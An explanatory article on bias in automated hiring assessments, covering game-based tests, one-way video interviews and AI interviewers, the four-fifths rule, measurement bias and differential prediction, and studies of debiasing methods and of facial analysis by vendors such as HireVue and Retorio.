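# Bias in AI-scored job interviews, video assessments and hiring games

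## What happens after the resume screen, and what counts as bias there?

Employers that receive hundreds or thousands of applications for one job often use software to assess the people who pass the resume screen. Some ask applicants to play short online games, called game-based assessments, and use the play data to predict whether each applicant suits the job. Others use one-way (or asynchronous) video interviews, in which applicants record answers to preset questions without an interviewer present, and a recruiter or a program rates the recordings later. The newest tool is the AI interviewer, a program that asks questions by voice or text, responds to the answers and records the conversation.

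In the Institute of Student Employers' *Student Recruitment Survey 2025*, which covers UK organisations that hire graduates and school leavers, 94% of employers named speed and efficiency as an advantage of AI in recruitment, and 67% named the potential for bias as a drawback. Bias can mean that fewer people from one group pass, that a tool scores equally able people differently, or that the same score predicts different job performance depending on the group. A study that finds one of these problems may reveal little about the others.

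### One applicant, step by step

Someone applying for a trainee job at a large bank fills in a form, uploads a resume and perhaps answers optional questions about her race and sex. Those answers are needed later to compare groups, but they are often missing. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between 2018 and 2022 through pymetrics, a vendor of hiring games. Only 40% of those people had reported their race. Each employer chose whether to let pymetrics collect the information.

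At the resume screen, software may pull out an applicant's degree and past jobs, and a recruiter or a preset rule decides whether they advance. The later stages apply only to applicants who pass this screen.

She then gets a link to the games. At pymetrics she would play 12 or 16 of them, built to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The software records how she plays, and a model for that job turns the record into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend", though some employers prefer a traffic-light display or five tiers. The vendor stores her play data and reuses it if she applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

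A person at the bank is supposed to act on that recommendation, but the number of applications leaves little room for individual judgment. Bommasani and colleagues found that the average position drew 2,404 applications and that the models did not recommend 41.8% of them, or about a thousand people per job. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. The data contain recommendations, not hiring decisions, so this is an assumption, but a reasonable one at that volume. It is weaker for small applicant pools. They cite earlier research in which employers with fewer applications still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

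If the bank uses a one-way video interview, she sees a question on the screen and records her answer. The tool records her face and voice, and speech recognition turns her words into a transcript. Products differ in which of these they use to score her. Often no software scores the recording, and a recruiter watches it later.

An AI interviewer collects the same kinds of material, except the face and voice if the interview is by text. But it chooses follow-up questions based on each applicant's answers, so recruiters may have to compare applicants for the same job who answered different questions.

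The human interview and the offer come last. A manager decides using an interviewer's impressions and notes. ISE found that at least 75% of the employers it surveyed met candidates face to face before hiring them. The order of the earlier steps varies. In the same survey, 15% of employers used recorded interviews in the first round of assessment and 35% in the second.

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, sort these systems by the most each is allowed to do: observe, recommend, prepare or execute. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision on its own. But a tool that only recommends can still end most applications, because applicants it doesn't recommend may never reach anyone with the power to overrule it.

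### How many employers use these tools

The most detailed figures by stage come from ISE, which defines automation as systems that apply preset rules or benchmarks, and AI as systems that learn from data to rank or recommend people. The table shows the share of 124 UK employers that used each assessment method in 2024/25 and, among those using it, who or what assessed candidates.

| Method | Employers using it | People alone | People with software | Preset rules alone | AI alone |
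|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume (CV) screening | 44% | 94% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Game-based assessment | 15% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Recorded video interview | 52% | 73% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Live online interview | 51% | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| In-person interview | 66% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Recorded interviews are common, but only about one employer in seven in this survey used software to rate them. Games are rarer but far more automated. Some of the table's percentages represent very few employers. For example, the 15% of game users that rely on AI alone are roughly three employers. The employers surveyed are mostly graduate recruiters in one country, and 62% of them expect to use AI in recruitment in future, so the table will soon be out of date.

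SHRM, the main association of human-resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 US HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers attract a large share of applications, so an applicant is more likely to encounter these tools than the overall figure implies. But most of the uses SHRM recorded are routine, such as parsing resumes and scheduling interviews, so 27% is better read as an upper limit on the share of organisations that score interviews with AI than as an estimate.

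Bommasani and colleagues cite a much higher figure of over 90% for US employers that screen or rank applicants by algorithm, but that category can include much simpler software than SHRM asked about. They also report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue, a vendor best known for video interviews, as of May 2023. Neither figure measures how many applicants receive an AI score for an interview.

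Evidence on AI interviewers in particular is poor. ISE's list of methods doesn't include them, and the one recent number comes from a commercial poll by Resume.org, a resume-building company, which asked 1,399 US workers in August 2025 about hiring at their firms. According to HRTech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025), 57% of companies used AI in hiring, 34% of those used it for interviews, and half of the companies using it for interviews let AI conduct them. That is about one company in ten, which is probably too high because the 57% is more than double SHRM's 27%. The poll is more useful on the data companies collect. Among those using AI for interviews, 65% transcribed them, 59% assessed tone or body language, and 58% collected facial recognition data.

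### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Comparisons between groups usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. US agencies have used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule since 1978, and it is in the federal regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). Under this rule, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

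Suppose 100 people from group A and 50 from group B play a hiring game, and 60 from A and 21 from B pass. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

A gap like this could be luck, so analysts add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues use the standard one for comparing two proportions:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

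Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the overall pass rate. In the example, $\hat{p}$ is 81/150, or 0.54, the denominator is about 0.086, and z is 0.18 / 0.086, or about 2.09. If the two groups had the same chance of passing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty, so the gap is statistically significant, but barely. If one more person from group B had passed, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.73, z would be about 1.86, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

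With large numbers, a gap can be statistically significant even when the impact ratio is above 0.8. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. With 10,000 people in each group, those rates would give a z of about 8, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Under the EEOC text, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Bommasani and colleagues use a fairly demanding definition, because they require a ratio below 0.8 as well as a z of at least 1.96. They apply it job by job, as the guidelines direct, because pooled rates can hide gaps in single positions.

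The ratio also changes with the pass mark, even when nobody's score changes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If an employer passes 60% of group A, about 48% of group B passes, and the ratio is 0.80. If the employer passes only the top 10% of group A, about 5.7% of group B passes, and the ratio is 0.57. The same vendor's model can therefore satisfy the rule at one employer and fail it badly at another.

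The result also depends on which stage is measured. Suppose the bank hires 20 of the 60 people from group A who passed the game and 10 of the 21 from group B. It has then hired 20% of each group's applicants, a ratio of 1.0, although the game alone had a ratio of 0.70. The agencies usually look at this "bottom line" first and do not expect the employer to examine each component if the whole process shows no adverse impact, though the 29 people in group B whom the game rejected might still consider it unfair.

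The calculation leaves some people out. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. Applicants who give up partway may also go uncounted. Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applications, so their rates describe only people who finished the games.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that liability for disparate impact, the legal claim based on such gaps, would remain because it is in the statute.

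### Three problems that share a name

A low impact ratio means that one group passed less often than another, but not necessarily that the scoring was unfair. Personnel psychologists have long distinguished unequal pass rates from unfair scoring. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, list adverse impact and differential prediction as distinct issues for any revision of the guidelines. Measurement bias means that equally able people from different groups receive systematically different scores. Differential prediction means that the same score predicts different job outcomes for different groups.

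To see how these differ, suppose 100 people from each group apply to the bank, the pass mark is 60 out of 100, and we know everyone's real skill.

Suppose a bank has advertised widely among people new to the field, most of them from group B. As a result, 60 applicants from group A have the skill to reach the pass mark, but only 42 from group B do. The tool scores every applicant correctly. The impact ratio is 0.70 and the gap is statistically significant, but there is no measurement bias, and people with the same score go on to do equally well in the job. The EEOC text allows for this case, since a special recruiting programme can make a group's applicant pool untypical.

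In another version of this example, the tool's speech recognition garbles the accent common in group B and lowers each of those applicants' scores by ten points. This time group B's applicants are stronger by ten points on average, so the two effects cancel. Sixty people from each group pass, and the impact ratio is 1.0. But someone from group B whose real skill is 65 scores 55 and fails, while someone from group A with the same skill passes. Nobody could detect this bias from pass rates alone.

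Job records might distinguish the two cases. In the second case, where the tool scores group B ten points too low, a hire from group B who scored 65 has the same skill as a hire from group A who scored 75, and should outperform a colleague from group A who also scored 65. This pattern is called differential prediction, and here it results from measurement bias. But if supervisors also rate group B's work ten points too low, the pattern disappears. The score then predicts the rating equally well for both groups, because both measures contain the same error.

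Differential prediction can also arise when the interview tool is accurate and the groups are equally skilled. If managers give new hires from group A better training, people with the same interview score will perform differently a year later, depending on their group. Fixing the interview software would not remove this difference, because it comes from what happened after hiring.

Pass rates alone are not enough to establish whether scoring is fair. A gap between groups can also be harmful when the scores are accurate. For example, a game may measure reaction time perfectly, but reaction time is a bad basis for choosing people to read contracts. For this reason, the EEOC guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, normally by validating it. Validation can mean showing, for example, that scores correlate with important parts of job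 performance or that the test's content represents the work. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

Some kinds of bias are much harder to test for than others. Comparing selection rates requires only a list of who passed and each applicant's group. To find measurement bias, a researcher needs either an independent measure of ability or a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of an application, such as the accent, and checks whether the score moves. Testing for differential prediction requires performance records, which exist only for people the employer hired, whom the tool had already favoured. With 4.2 million applications, Bommasani and colleagues could measure pass rates very precisely, but they did not test whether play in the games predicts performance at work.

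## How does software turn an interview answer into a score, and where can bias enter?

Vendors use two main designs. In the older one, developers collect thousands of interviews that people have rated and train a model to predict the ratings. In the newer one, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grades the transcript against a rubric. Both designs usually rely on speech recognition, so transcription errors carry over into the score.

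### A model that predicts human ratings

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial tool of the older kind. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and scored the applicants' one-way interviews with a major recruitment platform's standard software. Applicants answered five preset questions, with up to two minutes for each. To measure adaptability, one question asked about a time they had to change course during an assignment.

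The software transcribes the answer and ignores the sound and picture. It isn't given the applicant's resume, sex or race. A language model then turns the transcript into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vendor built this model on RoBERTa, which was trained to predict hidden words in a large number of documents, and then trained it further on interview transcripts. The tool also records which words occurred in the answer, ignoring order and grammar. Saying "team", for example, can raise an applicant's teamwork score.

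The last step is a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum with a brake on the weights. Let $x_i$ be all the numbers that describe answer $i$, and $y_i$ the rating that human experts gave it. Training picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is the total squared error in predicting the experts' ratings. The second part grows with the size of the weights, which limits how much the model relies on a word that happened to occur in a few good answers. A new applicant's score is $w \cdot x$ plus a constant. This score predicts the rating the experts would have given, and the formula doesn't include any measure of job performance.

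Each answer gets a score for communication and one for a second competency, such as composure or dependability. The average of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, is the applicant's result. Two or three experts rated each training answer, and they met regularly to keep their standards consistent. Avery and colleagues describe the training data as over 125,000 interviews in one place and as 125,000 interview evaluations in another, so it is unclear how many different people the model learned from.

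### Measurement bias as a formula

Write $\theta$ for an applicant's true level of some competency, $G$ for her group and $S$ for her score. The tool has no measurement bias between groups A and B if, at every level of $\theta$,

$$E[S \mid \theta, G=A] = E[S \mid \theta, G=B]$$

The symbol $E$ means an average. Among people with the same ability, the average score in group A should equal the average score in group B. Individual scores can still be wrong, as long as the errors don't raise or lower one group's average relative to the other's. In the bank example, where speech recognition garbled the accent common in group B, the two averages differed by ten points at every level of ability.

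The difference can also change with ability. Suppose a tool scores group A correctly but moves every group B score halfway towards 50. Someone in group B with a true level of 70 gets 60, and someone with a true level of 30 gets 40. If both groups have an average ability of 50, their average scores are identical, so comparing averages doesn't reveal the bias. But with a pass mark of 60, people in group B need a true level of 70 to pass. With a pass mark of 40, the bias favours group B, whose members need only 30.

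Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias*, apply this definition to machine learning. They also count a model as biased if its predictions follow the human ratings more closely in one group than in another.

Researchers cannot observe true ability $\theta$, so they usually substitute the human rating $Y$. The test then cannot detect prejudice among the raters, for the same reason that job records can hide supervisors' bias. If each rating equals true ability plus an amount $b_G$ that depends on the applicant's group, software that copies the ratings perfectly will pass the test. It will still give equally able people from groups A and B scores that differ by $b_A - b_B$.

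### What the raters bring

In the Brookings Institution working paper *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) studied how much ratings depend on who gives them. They took 100 recorded interviews from Aspiring Minds, a company whose software scores applicants on their words, voice and facial expressions. The applicants were Indian and answered in English. The graders were 926 people in the United States, recruited on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each grader rated three randomly chosen interviews on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how likely they would be to hire the person. The graders also filled in questionnaires about their own attitudes.

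Those attitudes predicted the ratings. In both countries, graders who trusted their feelings when making decisions gave higher marks, and so did graders with more elitist views, which surprised the researchers. More patriotic American graders gave the Indian applicants lower marks. In India, graders who supported women's rights more strongly were less likely to hire. The paper reports a positive effect of numeracy among the American graders in one passage and a negative effect in another.

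A rater who is harsh with everybody does little damage to any group if the vendor assigns interviews at random, and averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of that harshness. Raters who treat groups differently are a more serious problem. The experiment also provides some evidence of this, since the effect of elitism depended strongly on the applicant's gender among the Indian graders, though not among the American ones.

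Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that the software corrects for several human biases, because the effects of the graders' attitudes change sign when the outcome is the software's score minus the human rating. But the sign would change even if the software's scores were random, so this doesn't show that the software corrects for bias. Each applicant has one software score, which can't depend on which grader later watched the interview. If patriotic graders give lower ratings, subtracting those ratings from the software's scores gives a higher result.

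Their direct comparison of men and women is more useful, but small. They set the pass mark so that the software rejected the lowest third of the 100 applicants, then compared its decisions with those of human graders. The software's errors favoured women on two fairness measures. One of them, equal opportunity, compares the shares of men and women the software passes among those the human graders would pass. The difference shrank when they lowered the pass mark. But the software's score averaged positive emotion, composure and engagement, while the graders reported how willing they were to hire each applicant, so the two can disagree without either being biased. The software was also an experimental version with a smaller training set than the commercial product, and two of the five researchers worked for the company.

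To make its training labels, the company had at least three raters with a background in human resources or psychology score each video, then averaged their scores. Each rater scored 50 videos, and the company removed raters whose scores agreed poorly with the others'. This gets rid of careless or eccentric raters, but it doesn't correct a prejudice that most raters share, since a shared prejudice makes them agree more.

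### Other ways in

Even fair ratings can produce a biased score if the software can work out an applicant's group. A transcript is an imperfect guide to ability, so the prediction with the smallest average error is a compromise between the evidence about this person and the average of people like her. Let $r$, between 0 and 1, be the reliability of the evidence, and $\mu_G$ the average ability of group $G$ in the training data. If the features reveal the group completely, then under standard assumptions

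$$E[S \mid \theta, G] = r\theta + (1-r)\mu_G$$

The gap between equally able people is therefore $(1-r)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$. With a reliability of 0.6 and group averages ten points apart, it is four points. In an example from Tay and colleagues, the men in a training sample happen to be more conscientious than the women. The model may then treat signs of being male as signs of conscientiousness, and overrate men in a new pool where the two groups are equally conscientious.

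Interview features reveal information about a candidate's demographic group. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, trained models to predict gender from recorded mock interviews. Given one man and one woman, a model using only their words correctly identified which was which 73% of the time. The figure was 79% for facial expressions and movement, and 99% for the sound of the voice. So leaving out the gender field, as the tool in Avery and colleagues' experiment does, removes only the most obvious source of this information.

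A group may also supply too few training examples. Suppose that using a certain kind of phrase adds 0.8 points to a good answer's rating in group A but only 0.2 in group B, and that 90% of the training data comes from group A. If the phrase is equally common in both groups, a single model gives it about 0.74 points, which is nearly right for group A and far too high for group B. More data in the same proportions won't help, because the model will still mostly fit group A. Each tool needs testing to show whether this happens. Tay and colleagues note that a model may work equally well for a group that barely appears in its training data.

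Some answers never get a usable score, perhaps because the applicant says only two sentences or has a bad microphone. Booth and colleagues kept an interview only if their software could extract features from at least four of its six videos, and Aspiring Minds dropped poor videos and noisy audio from its training data. Such rules are sensible for research, but Tay and colleagues point out that groups may differ in access to good equipment and fast internet. The people a developer leaves out may therefore differ from those who remain. An employer also has to decide whether an unscored applicant gets a human review, a second attempt or a rejection. In one of Avery and colleagues' analyses by race, 1,036 interviews had a human score but only 990 had a software score. Unscorable answers could explain the difference, but so could other kinds of missing data.

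A stricter pass mark widens the gap in selection rates between groups, so all these entry points for bias matter most for popular jobs, where the employer passes only a few people.

### A large language model that grades the transcript

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes how the recruitment platform micro1 uses the newer design. The software reads the employer's job description and generates a list of skills and an interview plan. An AI interviewer then talks to the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, starting with one question for each skill and improvising follow-up questions. Applicants for technical jobs also do a short coding task. A large language model grades the transcript and the code, rating each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior". Recruiters get these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, an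 automated proctoring score and a link to the recording and full transcript, which they rarely open.

Scoring with a general-purpose language model requires no ratings of past interviews, so the model doesn't copy one vendor's panel of raters. But it learned from human writing, and developers usually tune such models with people's judgments of the models' answers. Either could teach it to associate a certain way of talking with competence. A trained scorer has a set of rated interviews that someone could check for gaps between groups, but a vendor using a general-purpose language model may have no such set.

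Bias can also enter before grading. If the job description asks for a skill that the work doesn't need and that one group has less often, the interview will still test for it. And because the AI interviewer adapts its follow-up questions, an applicant who starts hesitantly might get easier ones and fewer chances to show senior-level knowledge. Even a grader that treats every transcript alike could then rate her lower than an equally able applicant, because her transcript contains less evidence of her ability.

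An independent expert reviewed 60 recorded micro1 interviews and judged whether the applicant had shown any proficiency in each skill. The expert agreed with the software 96.1% of the time. This is encouraging, but the judgment was an easy one, and it covered only the boundary between "Not Familiar" and every higher level. It didn't test whether the software can distinguish "Mid-level" from "Senior", which may decide who makes a shortlist. The figure also depends on how often applicants lack a skill. If the right answer were yes in 90% of cases, a grader that always answered yes would agree with the expert 90% of the time. High overall agreement can also hide lower agreement for a small group.

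Outsiders can't check the rest of the process, because micro1 keeps its prompts and its method for combining the ratings secret. Two of the paper's four authors have micro1 affiliations, but according to the paper, the research team had no access to the system's internals. Aka and colleagues report that the software evaluates every candidate for a given role the same way, but equal treatment doesn't guarantee equal measurement. The bank's speech recognition in the earlier example also treated everyone the same way.

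### Removing features that reveal gender

Developers can try to reduce bias while training a model, and Booth and colleagues measured the downsides of doing so. They recruited 733 people, mostly university students, who answered six questions for an imaginary managerial job. Trained research assistants, usually four per interview, rated how hireable each person was. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical average ratings, so any difference a model produced between the sexes came from the modelling.

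The researchers trained one model on words, one on the sound of the voice, one on the face and body, and one on everything together. Then they repeatedly deleted the ten features that best revealed gender, until a model could no longer guess it. About 3,760 of 5,653 word features survived, along with 8 of 125 voice features and none of the 250 visual ones. In the table, accuracy is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The accuracy gap is the correlation for women minus the correlation for men. The impact ratio assumes that an employer passes the top 10% of candidates.

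| Features | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, after removal | Accuracy gap, before → after | Impact ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Face and body | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.52 → 0.80 |
| All combined | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.09 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.87 |

Adding audio and video to the transcript raised accuracy by only 0.01, but it more than doubled the accuracy gap and lowered the impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.76. On these data, there is little reason to use anything except the transcript.

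Removing the features that reveal gender worked well for the combined model, though it lost about a sixth of its accuracy. The model that used only words lost a fifth of its accuracy, and its impact ratio stayed about the same. A vendor that already relies on transcript scoring may therefore gain little from this method, at least for gender bias.

Chance alone lowers the impact ratios in this study, because Booth and colleagues always divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Selecting ten percent of 524 people means choosing about 52, and a ratio of 0.87 means roughly 28 people of one gender and 24 of the other. Choosing 52 of these people at random would give an average ratio of roughly 0.8. Only the visual model's 0.52 is clearly worse than random selection, and its rise to 0.80 came from removing nearly all of its predictive information.

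They also tried scaling each feature separately for men and women, so that both had the same average. This barely changed accuracy or the accuracy gap. It also made gender easier to guess from the word features, raising the success rate from 73% to 99%, probably because a word nobody used now had one value for men and another for women. The researchers advise against the method, and US law has banned adjusting employment test scores by group since 1991.

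### Rebalancing the training data

Developers can also change the examples that the model learns from, instead of removing features from its inputs. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) did this with 2,501 real applicants for service jobs at one US organisation. The applicants had recorded answers to five questions and filled in a personality-style questionnaire. The models learned to predict whether the organisation had passed each person to the next stage. It had passed 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants, which gives impact ratios of 0.77 and 0.62.

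The researchers copied the records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed until all three groups had the same pass rate in the training data. Using invented applicants, made by blending the data of real ones, worked about as well. They trained 9,702 models and tested each on applicants in their original proportions. The table shows the most accurate model for each kind of input when it passes half of the applicants.

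| Input | Training data | Agreement with the employer's decisions | Black/White impact ratio | Hispanic/White impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Questionnaire | Rebalanced | 58.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Transcript | Original | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Transcript | Rebalanced | 69.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Both | Rebalanced | 69.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

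Rebalancing raised the ratios in every case, but no model reached 0.80. For transcripts, the ratios rose by only 0.02 or 0.03, with no loss of accuracy. The gain was probably small because the model isn't given anyone's race. Duplicating the records of successful Black applicants can change scores only by changing the weights on words, which helps only to the extent that the groups use words differently. Equalizing the sizes of the groups as well raised the ratios by about another 0.01.

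The researchers also set the training pass rates of Black and Hispanic applicants at 1.4 times the White rate. Across all the transcript models, this raised the average Black/White ratio from 0.87 to 0.93 and the Hispanic/White ratio from 0.80 to 0.83, while agreement with the employer's decisions fell from 62.5% to 61.1%. These averages are much higher than the ratios in the table because they include many weaker models. The transcript model that best matched the employer's decisions had a Black/White ratio of 0.71, lower than the employer's own 0.77. Vendors normally pick the most accurate model, which may be one of those with the largest gaps.

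In both studies, "accuracy" means agreement with human judgments. If those judgments were prejudiced, a model that corrects for the prejudice will agree with them less, so some of its apparent loss of accuracy comes from removing the prejudice. Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the applicants whom rebalancing moved above the pass mark would have done the job any worse than those it moved below.

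## Do a candidate's face, appearance or background change the score?

Booth and colleagues' mock interviews gave little reason to score anything except the transcript, but for several years vendors sold scores based partly on applicants' faces. HireVue, the best known of them, stopped in 2020, but others continued.

### What facial scoring claimed to measure

In October 2019 Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, described the company's assessment to the Washington Post, in an article the Press Herald reprinted. A standard assessment took 30 minutes, had about six questions and yielded up to 500,000 data points. The software used an applicant's facial movements to estimate, for example, how excited she seemed about a task or how she would behave around angry customers. These movements could make up 29% of her score.

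Mondragon called them "Facial Action Units". The term comes from the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into small muscle movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 psychology study, used software to measure them. A program finds the face in one frame per second of video. A neural network estimates 31 action units and five other movements, such as putting a hand over the face, and the program averages each of these 36 numbers over the clip. Software can measure head position and gaze direction in a similar way.

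The remaining step resembles transcript scoring. According to *AVI-Personality* (2026), early research systems combined facial expressions and head movements with speech rate, pitch and word statistics, then used linear regression or a similar method to predict personality. Averaging these measurements discards their context, so a smile while describing a team's success counts the same as a smile while describing a colleague's illness.

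### Can a face reveal an emotion or a trait?

Many psychologists doubt that particular expressions reliably signal particular emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports a study of photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions, and researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific. Other participants judged the photographs differently when they also had the scenario. The photographs were posed, but applicants in interviews are unlikely to be more consistent than actors, who practise making feelings visible.

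How people read faces also seems to depend on culture. The two studies in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, conducted with a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that humans everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Software that learns from human ratings will therefore reflect the raters' culture.

Faces do carry some information, however. In 45,231 videos of people's reactions, the 2024 study found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But an applicant performing for a camera may show little of what she feels, and her feelings at that moment aren't enough to judge her suitability for a job. Suppose expressions correlate 0.5 with feelings, feelings during an interview correlate 0.3 with a lasting trait, and that trait correlates 0.2 with job performance. If expressions relate to performance only through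 these steps, and each relationship is linear, their correlation with performance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.03.

A vendor could test whether facial movements predict job performance without inferring emotions from them. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that the company had found such a correlation in certain customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter. That is a better argument than a claim to read character, but it applies only to jobs where the vendor has checked for the correlation. HireVue said it didn't need the information for most jobs.

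### The complaint against HireVue

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to EPIC's page on the case, *In re HireVue*, the company said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score. HireVue said its assessments could reveal "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

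EPIC accused HireVue of deception because the company denied using facial recognition. HireVue had told the radio station WBUR (2019) that it had never used the technology "to identify candidates". EPIC argued that the FTC's definition also covers software that analyses facial geometry to predict expressions or emotions. Both could be right about the facts, since the software was meant to interpret faces without identifying people. But an applicant who heard that HireVue didn't use facial recognition could easily have concluded that her face didn't affect her score.

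EPIC also called the practice unfair because applicants could not opt out, see their scores or learn how the software produced them. The complaint relied largely on HireVue's own descriptions of the product, so it is good evidence of what the company promised, but it doesn't measure whether the scores favoured any group. EPIC's page on the case lists no FTC ruling.

HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had dropped visual analysis. Zuloaga (2021) wrote in the company's statement, *Industry leadership*, that in most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than the rest of the assessment did, and added little predictive power to language. SHRM dates the removal to March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint. Zuloaga's post places the decision "earlier this year", which makes sense only if she drafted it in 2020. Public pressure also played a part. HireVue's chief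 executive, Kevin Parker, told SHRM that the visual component by then contributed so little that "it wasn't worth the concern it was causing people".

It may seem odd that something worth up to 29% of a score could add so little. Suppose that a measure of the words correlates $r_w = 0.40$ with job performance, a measure of the face correlates $r_f = 0.20$, and the two correlate $r_{wf} = 0.30$ with each other. The best weighted sum of both has a correlation $R$ with performance, where

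$$R^2 = \frac{r_w^2 + r_f^2 - 2\,r_w r_f r_{wf}}{1 - r_{wf}^2}$$

Adding the face to the words raises $R$ from 0.40 to 0.41, but the face receives 19% of the total weight when both measures are on the same scale.

That weight can still hurt people. If the software reads one group's faces a full standard deviation too low, the group's scores fall by about 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of everyone else passes, only about 6.7% of that group does, an impact ratio of 0.67. The gain in accuracy is too small to justify that risk. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern.

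On the day of the announcement, HireVue also published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which found no operational risks for HireVue's clients. The audit covered one representative pre-built assessment for early-career applicants. Drage and Mackereth write in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022) that HireVue changed its product following the audit, but Zuloaga presented the change and the audit as separate.

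### Glasses, headscarves and bookshelves

In February 2021 the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) published a test of Retorio, a Munich start-up whose software rated people in videos on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), BR's guide to its investigative methods, describes the design. The team made several hundred clips. In some, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and manner. For others, video producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people. The test was counterfactual because each comparison changed one factor.

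Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* gives the direction of the main shifts:

| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darkened picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf in the background | Asian test subject | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |
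| Altered sound | Same videos | Little effect |

The digitally altered clips are the strongest evidence. An actress may hold herself slightly differently each time she changes clothes, but adding a bookshelf to the video doesn't change her performance. If the software gives identical clips identical scores, the change in score must have come from the bookshelf, which has no bearing on how well someone will do a job.

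The test provides less evidence about bias between groups. It involved few people, and some changes helped the applicant by lowering the neuroticism score, which employers usually prefer to be low. The darkened video tested lighting rather than skin colour. Still, some of these features are more common in certain groups. Religious dress is one example, and poorer applicants may have worse lighting and no tidy study.

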